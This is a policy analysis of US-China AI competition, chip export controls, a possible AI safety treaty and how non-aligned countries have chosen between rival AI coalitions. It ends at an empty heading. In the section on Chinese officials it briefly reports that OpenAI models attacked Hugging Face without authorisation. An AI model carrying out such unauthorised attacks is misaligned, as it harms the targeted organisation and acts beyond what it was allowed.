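American officials from both parties have said since 2022 that they want to stay well ahead of China in AI. If the United States backed a treaty that denied chips to non-parties for the sake of safety, China could point to years of speeches giving a different reason for the same restriction. The speeches probably make a safety motive harder to believe, mostly because American chip policy has matched them. But rivals have signed demanding treaties while denouncing each other. Some Americans also distrust an AI treaty as much as Beijing might.

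### What American officials have said

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the best-known statement on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the chip controls began. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He did not mention preventing AI accidents. He praised the recent controls on Russia for showing that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and weaken their forces over time.

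In an opinion article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that November, Lamb (2022) discussed the speech alongside the new US security strategy, which he said showed a "Cold War mentality". One commentator's article doesn't show what the Chinese government believed. Sullivan saw no conflict between rivalry and diplomacy. In a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summarised Biden's approach as "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely, and he thought this could work even with very powerful AI.

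The Trump administration was blunter. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. It treats denying computing power to adversaries as a matter of both "geostrategic competition" and national security. It recommends countering Chinese influence in international bodies, using tariffs if necessary to make allies adopt American controls, and not relying solely on treaty bodies to coordinate those controls.

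Some of the plan's language is awkwardly close to the case for a treaty. The plan proposes to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation and investment, while the case for a treaty is concerned with free-riding on other countries' restraint. The plan also suggests using location checks built into AI chips to make sure the chips are not in "countries of concern". A treaty's inspectors might use the same feature to confirm that a member's chips are where it declared them, so China would have reason to ask which purpose the checks served.

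Under the plan, government agencies would test advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it describes these risks mainly as threats to American national security, and it does not offer China renewed access to chips in return for reducing them.

On 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but said "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The Irish Times' *Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence are part of ‘sick conspiracy’* (2026) reports that he also called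 himself the only guardrail AI needed.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, has tried to combine the themes of American dominance and cooperation with Beijing. In May 2026 he said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, as Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI. Two days later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the United States as the superhero and China as the supervillain of the AI contest, according to an article reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

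Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November was much milder. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, describes his plans for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents and share methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they would have to reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", and that nobody should have illusions about their differences. Reuters described this as cooperating on risk while competing for AI supremacy, but "supremacy" was the agency's word.

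### What Chinese officials have said

China's cabinet also published a plan, in July 2017, to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States therefore has its own reason to doubt that China would accept a treaty only for safety's sake. The plan focused on China's own progress and did not propose denying chips to anyone, but China had no advanced chips that other countries depended on.

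Chinese leaders usually present themselves as opponents of monopoly. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He did not name the United States. Some Americans have criticized the White House plan on similar grounds. *Reading between the lines*, a comparison by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the American approach tries to make other countries dependent on American technology, and that the plan treats partners largely as customers or as obstacles to bring into compliance. The think tank still supported the plan's aim of countering China in governance bodies.

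In a Newsweek interview published on 30 September 2026, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, urged the United States not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). He called for the two countries to install "guardrails and brakes" together instead of engaging in an arms race.

Xie also argued that openness makes AI safer. In July, OpenAI models had attacked the startup Hugging Face without authorisation, and Hugging Face had used a freely available Chinese model to stop them. Xie concluded that decoupling and "enclosure" were the real sources of risk. This directly challenges trade restrictions on non-parties, because Xie denies that withholding technology prevents harm. One incident is weak evidence for such a general claim, and a model that can help stop an attack may also help somebody launch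 one. Just over two weeks later, China proposed its own controls on AI exports, partly to prevent misuse.

### How American officials justified the ozone restrictions

In public, American officials described the ozone treaty almost entirely as environmental cooperation. When Reagan (1987) asked the Senate to approve it, he wrote of "cooperative measures to protect a vital global resource". In a statement the following April, he called the treaty "a model of cooperation" (Reagan Library, 1988).

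His instructions to the negotiators were more commercial. In a memorandum of 25 June 1987, the White House (1987) asked for a trade provision that would "best protect U.S. industry in world markets" by restricting CFC-related imports from countries that did not join or comply. The provision was meant to stop countries from profiting by staying out and to ensure that taking part did not put American companies at a disadvantage. So a foreign government that suspected a commercial motive would have been partly right.

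Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, recalled in his memoir that some Europeans suspected American companies of having secretly developed CFC substitutes and wanting to take over Europe's export markets. Americans also thought in terms of trade rivalry. When the United States proposed rules that could let large CFC producers block the treaty, an environmental lawyer complained that this would give American "trade rivals" a veto over environmental policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*.

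The internal documents also show a genuine health motive. The National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers, *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), includes an analysis by Reagan's economic advisers, who had at first been sceptical of regulation. They estimated that freezing CFCs and then cutting them by 20 percent would prevent about 993,000 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. Secretary of State George Shultz also warned that, without a treaty, American courts would probably force the government to restrict CFCs anyway, leaving American companies with costs their foreign competitors did not face.

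The treaty therefore served health and commerce at once, and neither aim required China or India to fall behind. In an April 1987 strategy paper, the National Security Council wanted to encourage both countries to sign, because they might become major producers. The later instructions offered poorer countries a grace period until 2000 to increase their consumption. Officials could of course have had other motives that they did not write down, but the contrast with the White House's AI plan is large:

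| | Ozone policy, 1987 | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for American industry | Not to lose out by taking part | To win the race and set global standards |
| Approach to China | Encourage it to sign | Deny it computing power |
| Target of trade restrictions | Imports from countries that do not join or comply | Exports to adversaries |
| How a country escapes them | Join or comply | No route given |

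This comparison suggests that a rival's self-interest isn't enough to create strategic stigma. A country can expect to benefit from joining an agreement even if it believes the rival wants to protect its own industry, but it can hardly expect to benefit if the rival's stated aim is to keep it behind.

### Why the speeches might matter

The timing of the American statements makes a safety explanation look like a pretext. Just before the controls began, Sullivan described the aim of keeping a large lead, and the White House repeated it three years later. A president who announced in 2027 that the same chips had to stay out of China because AI was dangerous would be giving a new reason for an old policy. The president might be sincere, since evidence of danger has grown and governments can change their minds, but China couldn't tell that from the restriction alone.

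This talk is harder to dismiss as one politician's attempt to win votes because Democrats and Republicans have described the same goal for four years, and the January 2026 licensing rule made that goal a condition of chip sales. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their emphasis on AI's value in global competition makes ambitious joint action very difficult.

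Selling restricted chips in trade deals weakens the safety explanation further. If a chip is too dangerous for China to have, paying Washington 25 percent of the price doesn't make it safer. A government concerned with safety would presumably ask what the buyer planned to train, but the administration negotiated over revenue and magnets.

However, the same sales are evidence against containment. A government determined to hold China back would not want Nvidia to sell it the H200 at any price. The sales fit a third motive, which is to trade chips for whatever Washington wants most at the time. China might find that motive easier to deal with than containment, but it would have to expect Washington to reopen the bargain later. The sales had produced little by September 2026. Trump and Xi had discussed guardrails in Beijing in May without signing anything, and the licensed chips were still not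 moving, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

### Why governments might discount them

China does not appear to treat hostile speech as a reason to stop talking. Eleven days after Trump's remarks in Ireland, Xi was at the White House for the summit that produced the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. China gave up little by taking these steps, so they do not show that it would ignore the same remarks when deciding whether to admit inspectors.

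Washington's statements have also been a poor guide to its next actions. Six days after Bessent's conciliatory speech, the administration released its new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, a rule that Bessent's own department had helped direct. An official in Beijing who relied on the speech would have misjudged American intentions. American officials who relied on Xie's praise of openness would have made a similar mistake, because China's export control proposal came soon after it. Both governments have reason to give more weight to rules than to speeches, whether friendly or hostile.

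The Cold War offers a stricter test, because the two sides signed treaties that demanded substantial sacrifices. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and on 12 June 1987 he stood at the Berlin Wall and challenged the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to tear it down. On 8 December that year, the two men signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let the other side's inspectors watch.

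Hostile speech does not rule out a demanding treaty between rivals, though Reagan had softened his language by 1987 and had already met Gorbachev twice. More importantly, the missile treaty relied less on promises than a chip treaty would. Each side could watch the other destroy its missiles, so the Soviet Union did not have to believe that Reagan wished it well. Inspectors could similarly check whether China was keeping to a limit on AI training, but they could not check whether Congress would still allow chip sales to China five years later. China would have to judge that from American laws, past conduct and public statements, so the speeches matter more for the promise of chips than for the limits on AI.

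### Who would want to bargain?

The gap between two rivals affects which of them would accept limits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries each value winning the race at 10, losing it at 0, and a treaty that keeps them roughly level at 4. If the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, racing has an expected value of 7 for the leader and 3 for its rival, so only the rival would sign.

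Bessent's claim that China will discuss guardrails because it is behind fits this reasoning, as does his doubt that the talks would happen if China were far ahead. But the example also implies that the United States would refuse to sign, so an American lead would bring China into talks without producing a treaty.

Fear of catastrophe can change the leader's decision. If the leader in the example would lose 20 in a catastrophe, it prefers the treaty once it believes racing has more than about an 11 percent chance of causing one. Trump's claim that critics were warning of things that "won't happen" may therefore matter more than his wish to win.

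The lead may also be smaller than the speeches suggest. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, rated Trump's claim half true in January. The United States had a commanding lead in chips, but experts put Chinese models only a few months behind. If American officials came to see the race as close, they would have more to gain from mutual limits. They might also tighten the chip controls, which they could do without China's agreement.

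### American distrust of a binding deal

Many Americans who want to stay ahead of China also oppose signing anything with it. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, supports talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms but warns against enforceable limits. It argues that a treaty would restrain the side that honoured it and help the side that did not.

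R Street cites two earlier arms treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. By the time Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, the others had organised their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. R Street expects AI to be even harder to limit by treaty, because there is no equivalent of a ship's tonnage to measure and a compliant research programme looks the same as one that cheats.

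The Soviet case is a serious warning against trusting signatures, but the 1972 convention had no inspection system, so it is weak evidence about a treaty that has one. R Street also overlooks chips, which are AI's closest equivalent to tonnage, although better algorithms let each chip do more. The naval example is harder to answer, since inspections cannot stop a country from leaving openly after its rivals have slowed down. To address this, MIRI's draft would make a departing country surrender its large clusters, but someone would have to enforce that against a great power.

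Better inspections would not satisfy officials who object to international control itself. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of the largest economies, not to govern AI. China wants a larger role for the United Nations, so the two governments disagree about who should write the rules as well as what the rules should say.

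American critics fear that a treaty would let China catch up, while Chinese critics fear that it would keep China behind. The first fear fits a ceiling on training, which limits the leading country most, and the second fits a ban on selling chips to non-parties, which hurts countries that cannot make their own. A treaty with both could therefore give each side a clause to object to, even if neither intended to cheat.

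American opinion varies. In September 2026, Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for action to slow AI development. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, also wanted safety measures, but said that losing the American edge to China would threaten national security.

A president who signed an AI treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate to ratify it. Reagan could describe the ozone treaty to both senators and foreign governments as a health and environmental measure, and the Senate approved it within three months. Senators such as Jim Banks, who has warned that China is eroding America's lead in AI, would probably want to hear that an AI treaty protected that lead. Making that argument to win their votes would also give Beijing more reason to believe the treaty was containment.

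## How have non-aligned countries responded when pressed to choose a side?

An AI treaty would need support from many countries that are neither close American allies nor exclusive partners of China. Some, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, buy large numbers of chips. Others, such as Malaysia, host data centres that Chinese companies could use. In January 2025, Washington sorted these countries into tiers that set how many chips they could buy. In August 2026, Reuters reported that Washington was preparing to tell its partners not to join a rival Chinese organisation.

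Some non-aligned countries have since joined the American coalition and others the Chinese one, while Kazakhstan has joined both. Their choices suggest that they can accept restrictions aimed at China but do not want to give up one supplier to keep the other. Neither coalition limits how companies build AI, so these choices are only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a safety treaty.

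### The three tiers of January 2025

The Biden administration published its "AI diffusion" rule a week before it left office. Hmaidi and Chang, in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, a commentary from the German think tank MERICS, describe how it divided the world:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, such as Germany and France | No limit |
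| 2 | About 120 others, including India, Indonesia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Kazakhstan | Capped |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Barred |

The basic cap for a middle-tier country was about 50,000 H100-class chips for 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington to adopt similar export controls and stop chips from reaching China. Data-centre operators could also buy more if they joined a verification scheme and shared information about their customers.

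The rule resembled the proposed treaties in that a country could get more chips by accepting conditions. But the conditions were meant to keep chips from China, and a country could accept them without limiting its own AI development. Washington also wrote them alone. The rule required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, which had more to do with American leadership than with Chinese access. Hmaidi and Chang thought that Western allies shared the worry about China's military, but that few accepted what the pair called Washington's "claim to AI hegemony".

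The rule put ten European Union members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one, so a cloud company with customers in Austria might have preferred to build in Germany, where it would not need a permit. Hmaidi and Chang judged the caps high enough to make little difference in the short run, but they still found resentment in many European capitals because Washington had imposed the rule unilaterally. These were mostly American allies, so the episode shows only that a government can resent being ranked even when it loses few chips. A non-aligned government with larger plans would have objected to both the ranking and the loss of chips.

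The Gulf states did have larger plans and bargained with Washington directly. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. President Trump arrived in Riyadh the same day, and during his trip Saudi and Emirati companies announced huge data-centre projects that would use American chips.

The department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. But diplomatic complaints may not have been decisive, because the new administration had a motive to criticise its predecessor's policy and Nvidia had also lobbied against the rule. Hmaidi and Chang had expected Trump to keep it.

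The caps never applied in practice, so we can't tell from the rule whether middle-tier countries would have adopted export controls to get more chips. Those countries did learn that American terms could change within four months, and that a country with money to invest might do better by negotiating alone than by meeting the published conditions.

### Two coalitions that ask little

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI and its supply chains, began in December 2025. According to ITIF (2026), its seven founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. MeriTalk reported that Qatar became the eighth member on 12 January 2026. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that India and the United Arab Emirates had joined by the time of a summit in Washington that June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic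 initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama among the countries due to sign that week.

The coalition had 25 signatories by August. Its declaration is not binding. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and Washington encourages them to coordinate export controls and depend less on its adversaries for minerals, chips and AI models. In a June interview in IANS's *AI security* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the coalition, called it flexible and "a two-way street". His examples of its work included $50 million of aid for a logistics platform in Panama and a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University.

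A wider group of 35 countries signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A safety treaty would require nearly the opposite, so a country's signature on the statement is weak evidence of whether it would sign a treaty.

China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By early August it had 37 members, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Members include Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, Brazil and South Africa, but not India, Saudi Arabia or the Emirates. Any state may join. A council of members makes decisions, and the work is mostly training, joint research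 and matching countries that need AI services with those that supply them.

China can offer these countries things they want, including training and inexpensive AI models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China plans about 5,000 training places through regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Shortly before the launch, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone may download and modify. It is near the top of one performance ranking and costs much less to run than the leading American models.

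WAICO's membership is weak evidence of a revolt against American restrictions. Joining requires almost nothing of a government. The January 2025 rule would have barred about ten of the 37 early members, including Russia, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and Belarus, from buying advanced chips, so they had no American supply to lose by joining. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly looks like a way to group AI projects that China was already running with individual countries.

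The signing ceremonies suggest that many governments treated membership as routine. When five more countries signed on 31 July, Brunei and Togo sent ministers, Iran and Sudan sent their ambassadors in Beijing, and Vietnam sent the diplomat temporarily in charge of its embassy (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

Blablová thinks American policy is part of WAICO's appeal, because Washington's rapid changes, such as briefly requiring export licenses for foreign access to Anthropic's models, may make China look like the more predictable partner. Countries drawn to WAICO for this reason would be reacting to American restrictions, but mainly to their inconsistency. China may lose this advantage, because its agencies have discussed with Alibaba and other companies whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies'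 models.

Membership growth also slowed after the summer. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that when China's legislature ratified the founding agreement in November, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, one more than in early August. The ministry said that China was taking the lead in ratifying and would work to get the organisation physically running, which implies that the organisation was not yet doing much.

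### The letter telling partners to choose

On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a reprint of the report, quotes the draft as saying that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". According to Reuters, Washington hoped to deprive China of resources in the AI race by making countries choose.

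In June, Helberg had described a flexible partnership that its members would help to shape, but the draft called a signature "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, points out that the declaration is non-binding and that the letter was an attempt to make up for this. A government that had signed in June would have learned in August that it had apparently promised more than the declaration said.

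The Chinese government quickly took the opposite position. On 19 August its spokesman, Lin Jian, said that every country had the right to choose its partners according to its own needs (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026). This principle suited Beijing because the letter would have discouraged Washington's partners from joining WAICO. Only one country was known to belong to both coalitions.

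The State Department had not sent the letter by 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times. The wording could still change. So no government has had to answer a formal demand to choose, and nobody knows how many would leave one coalition to stay in the other. The draft can't explain WAICO's growth either, because at least 37 of WAICO's 38 members had signed before Reuters revealed the draft.

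### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June and WAICO three weeks later. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both agreements. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary by Assel Bitabar for a British defence think tank, explains what the country wanted from each side. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports. The government hopes that AI will both improve the rest of the economy and become an export industry, but the country can't make the technology it needs.

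Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers both use an American chip, Nvidia's H200, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export license. A much larger project is under construction at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The minister says the site will run 100,000 chips, including Nvidia's newest, with a planned investment of $10 billion. That many chips would be at least twice the basic cap in the January 2025 rule, although a verified operator could have bought more.

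Kazakhstan's AI models draw on both American and Chinese work. Two of the main Kazakh-language models build on models from the American company Meta, while another, AlemLLM, came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI. Kazakh teachers use OpenAI's software. Kazakhstan can therefore mix suppliers of models much more easily than suppliers of chips. Hmaidi and Chang wrote in February 2025 that other countries would have to follow American rules until someone else could supply high-end chips, and this is still true for Kazakhstan's supercomputers.

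President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev defended the WAICO decision on grounds of influence as well as supply. He told the Shanghai conference that no country "should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence", and that every state should have the chance to build its own infrastructure and institutions. China gave him an unusually prominent place, beside Xi Jinping and second in the speaking order, before the UN secretary-general.

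Alekeyev argues that Kazakhstan offers each power something different. It gives China's new organisation, WAICO, a visible partner, and Tokayev has offered to host WAICO's first meeting, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It offers the United States a platform for promoting voluntary safety rules that six American companies signed at the White House in September. On 6 November, Tokayev also co-hosted a meeting on AI security with the king of Jordan and Central Asian leaders. In Alekeyev's view, foreign powers already control the chips and the leading models, but a smaller country can still influence the rules.

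This sympathetic account comes from a Kazakh newspaper, and a speech about agency can make dependence sound better than it is. But the policy is older than either coalition. Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China and has long followed what it calls a "multi-vector" foreign policy, maintaining useful relations with competing powers without allying exclusively with any of them. It therefore didn't need a particular grievance about chips to join both coalitions.

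Kazakhstan also has more to bargain with than most countries in its position. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium American reactor operators received. The Times of Central Asia notes that it produces beryllium, titanium and other metals that advanced industries need, and that one company plans to make gallium, which chipmakers use. Washington could delay chip licenses if Kazakhstan refused to leave WAICO, but that would mean pressing a supplier Washington had just recruited for its minerals.

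By November the government had not commented publicly on the draft letter and was still working with both sides. That month, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration, a further agreement that aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Kazakhstan was not among them, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Most other Pax Silica members did not sign either, so Kazakhstan's absence may not be a penalty for joining WAICO. The signatories were the seven founders, Qatar, the Emirates and India.

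### India, the Gulf states and Indonesia

The January 2025 rule treated all the countries below alike, so their later choices can't simply be a reaction to how it classified them.

| Country | Tier in the 2025 rule | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 | Member | Not among the 37 early members |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | Member | Not among the 37 early members |
| Singapore | 2 | Member | Not among the 37 early members |
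| Kazakhstan | 2 | Member | Member |
| Indonesia | 2 | Not a member | Member |
| Brazil | 2 | Not a member | Member |

India was outside the top tier in 2025 but joined the American coalition in 2026. It has disputes with China, including over their border and China's opposition to India's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it may see some advantage in restrictions that apply to China but not to India. The best evidence of this is the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up five working groups to protect sensitive technology but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). India agreed to help design these protections before knowing exactly what they would require.

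India probably would not have joined Pax Silica if it objected in principle to withholding technology. It has attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades for putting it in the inferior category, whereas in Pax Silica it signs the same documents as Japan and Britain. India may care more about this difference in status than about the restrictions themselves. Its conduct is equally consistent with simply wanting chips and investment.

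The Emirates and Qatar made the same choice as India. Both are wealthy buyers that depend on American chips and already had close security ties with Washington, so they are less typical of non-aligned countries. Saudi Arabia wants chips just as much, but it joined neither WAICO's first wave nor the ten San Francisco signatories, and has so far relied mainly on direct deals with Washington.

Indonesia, by contrast, signed the WAICO agreement, though it still buys American chips. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed for Indonesia, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers. Indonesia may have been thinking more about development than about taking China's side when it sent an economic minister, although governments choose signatories for many reasons.

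Joining the American coalition has not guaranteed better access to those chips. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. On 16 November, the day Combs reported the signing, Washington released its new chip rule, which put Singapore under the same license requirements as Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all members of the Chinese coalition, WAICO. A government deciding whether to give up WAICO to protect its chip supply would want to know why joining Pax Silica had not earned Singapore an exemption.

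### What these countries seem to object to

These governments have accepted many restrictions. Kazakhstan waited for its license and then ordered far more American chips. India, Qatar and the Emirates joined a coalition whose leading member openly wants to keep technology from China, so they did not treat a policy of containing China as a reason to stay out. Believing that a restriction serves containment seems to deter countries that are not the target much less than it deters China.

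Exclusivity is harder for them to accept because it would take away something they already have. The earlier model of the decision to join illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a country has the same benefits of joining and cost of compliance as in the first example, but yielding to Washington has a political cost of only 1 because the United States is not its rival. It would join if it thought the probability of a containment motive was below 0.57. If it also had to give up a relationship with China worth 3, that threshold would fall to 0.14. A government that put the probability at 0.2 would therefore join the open agreement but refuse the exclusive one.

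There is weaker evidence that these countries also want a say in the rules. Tokayev asked for one, and Europeans resented a rule that Washington imposed on them, even though it did them little harm. But Kazakhstan and India joined coalitions that the great powers had already designed, and China applied to supplier clubs whose rules it had not written. Leaders often ask publicly for a say, then join without one to get access. A lack of influence may well make an agreement less popular without keeping many countries out.

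These conclusions rest on what a few governments did over less than two years, usually without fully explaining their motives in public. Countries that still have good access to chips have little reason to object to restrictions in principle. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil might respond differently after a year of waiting for licenses under the November rule.

An AI treaty could force these countries to make the choice that Kazakhstan has so far avoided, even if it mentioned neither WAICO nor Pax Silica. If China stayed out, a ban on selling it chips and chipmaking equipment would do Kazakhstan little harm unless China retaliated, because Kazakhstan makes neither. The certification scheme's ban on imports made with uncertified AI could do such countries more harm. Chatham House cites a count of nearly one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, and companies in many non-aligned countries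 have presumably built products on them. If China were uncertified, those companies might have to replace their models or stop selling to treaty members.

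## Which treaty designs could make the restrictions look less like containment?

If members of an AI treaty refuse to sell chips to non-parties, somebody loses trade, however the treaty is worded. But its drafters can choose who falls under the ban, who applies it and what a country gains by complying. Those choices could lower *p*, the probability that a suspicious government assigns to a containment motive, or make the promise of access more credible. Most of them would also require members to give up some control, and several would lose votes in the US Senate.

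Researchers who design such treaties have mostly studied whether the controls would work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Three would control exports of AI chips, and two of those would also control chipmaking equipment and cap chip production. The paper compares their technical feasibility but not their legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. The case for the features below therefore comes mainly from older treaties, or from reasoning about what a coalition seeking containment would refuse to offer.

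| Feature | Closest precedent | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct decides a country's status | Chemical weapons treaty | Moderate: India joined it but rejected the NPT |
| Exemption for outsiders who comply | Ozone treaty | One likely case, Taiwan |
| Equal limits on members | Ozone and chemical weapons treaties | Moderate, but members gave up less |
| China as co-author | Nuclear and missile supplier clubs | Mixed: China applied to clubs it had not designed |
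| Decisions by a joint body | Ozone fund's committee | Weak: it arrived together with the money |
| Delayed start | Ozone and chemical weapons treaties | Some support from laboratory experiments |
| Funding or shared benefits | Ozone fund | The strongest |
| Guaranteed access | Nuclear fuel reserve | Argument only |
| Separation from national controls | No close one | Argument only |

### Who falls under the ban

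A treaty with a conduct rule lets a country buy chips if it passes tests that any country could pass, such as declaring its large chip clusters, admitting inspectors and keeping training runs below a limit. A coalition that wanted to hold China back would avoid writing a test China could pass, because it would then have to sell China chips. Offering such a test is therefore some evidence of a safety motive. India's record supports this idea. India rejected the NPT but joined the chemical weapons treaty, which any state could join on the same terms.

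A conduct test requires much more checking than a country list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls assume someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through other countries and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power, but the controls don't themselves provide any of these abilities. A licensing officer with a country list can refuse every Chinese buyer without knowing what any of them would do with the chips, whereas a conduct test requires inspectors to find out. It also requires members to sell to a rival that passes.

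Drafters can also disguise a fixed list of countries as a test that any country could pass. The NPT's 1967 cut-off is worded as a rule about conduct, but no sixth country could ever qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. The American licensing condition of January 2026, that China's computing must not exceed America's, has a similar fault, because China could meet it only by staying behind.

An exemption for outsiders that comply, like the one in Article 4 of the ozone treaty, would let a country buy chips without signing anything. In the earlier example, that offer lowered a suspicious government's *p* from 0.6 to 0.3. It would also suit Taiwan, which probably could not sign. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts international inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy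 Agency. However, their draft has no general exemption, since only parties may own large clusters of AI chips.

The exemption weakens the reason to join, since an outsider could get the chips and still stop complying without giving twelve months' notice. The exemption would also do little for China if only members judged compliance, because Washington could block a favourable finding.

Equal limits on American and allied developers are probably the most convincing signal, because the leading country gives up the most under them. Suppose a coalition seeking containment would accept these limits with probability 0.1, and one seeking safety would accept them with probability 0.6. A government that initially put the probability of containment at 0.6 would lower it to 0.2 after seeing the coalition accept them.

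MIRI's draft treaty would also place substantial restrictions on its own members. An American company that wanted to train a model with more than 10²² operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at its data centre. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty that would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. They also reject the exemption that some proposals give to a shared international laboratory, which could become a loophole for the host country.

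Rules that apply equally to every country can still preserve existing inequalities between them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 6 percent, though the owners of many other chips are unknown. If production caps kept national stocks near their present levels, China would stay far behind in its capacity to run AI models, even though nobody could train larger ones.

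### Who writes and applies the rules

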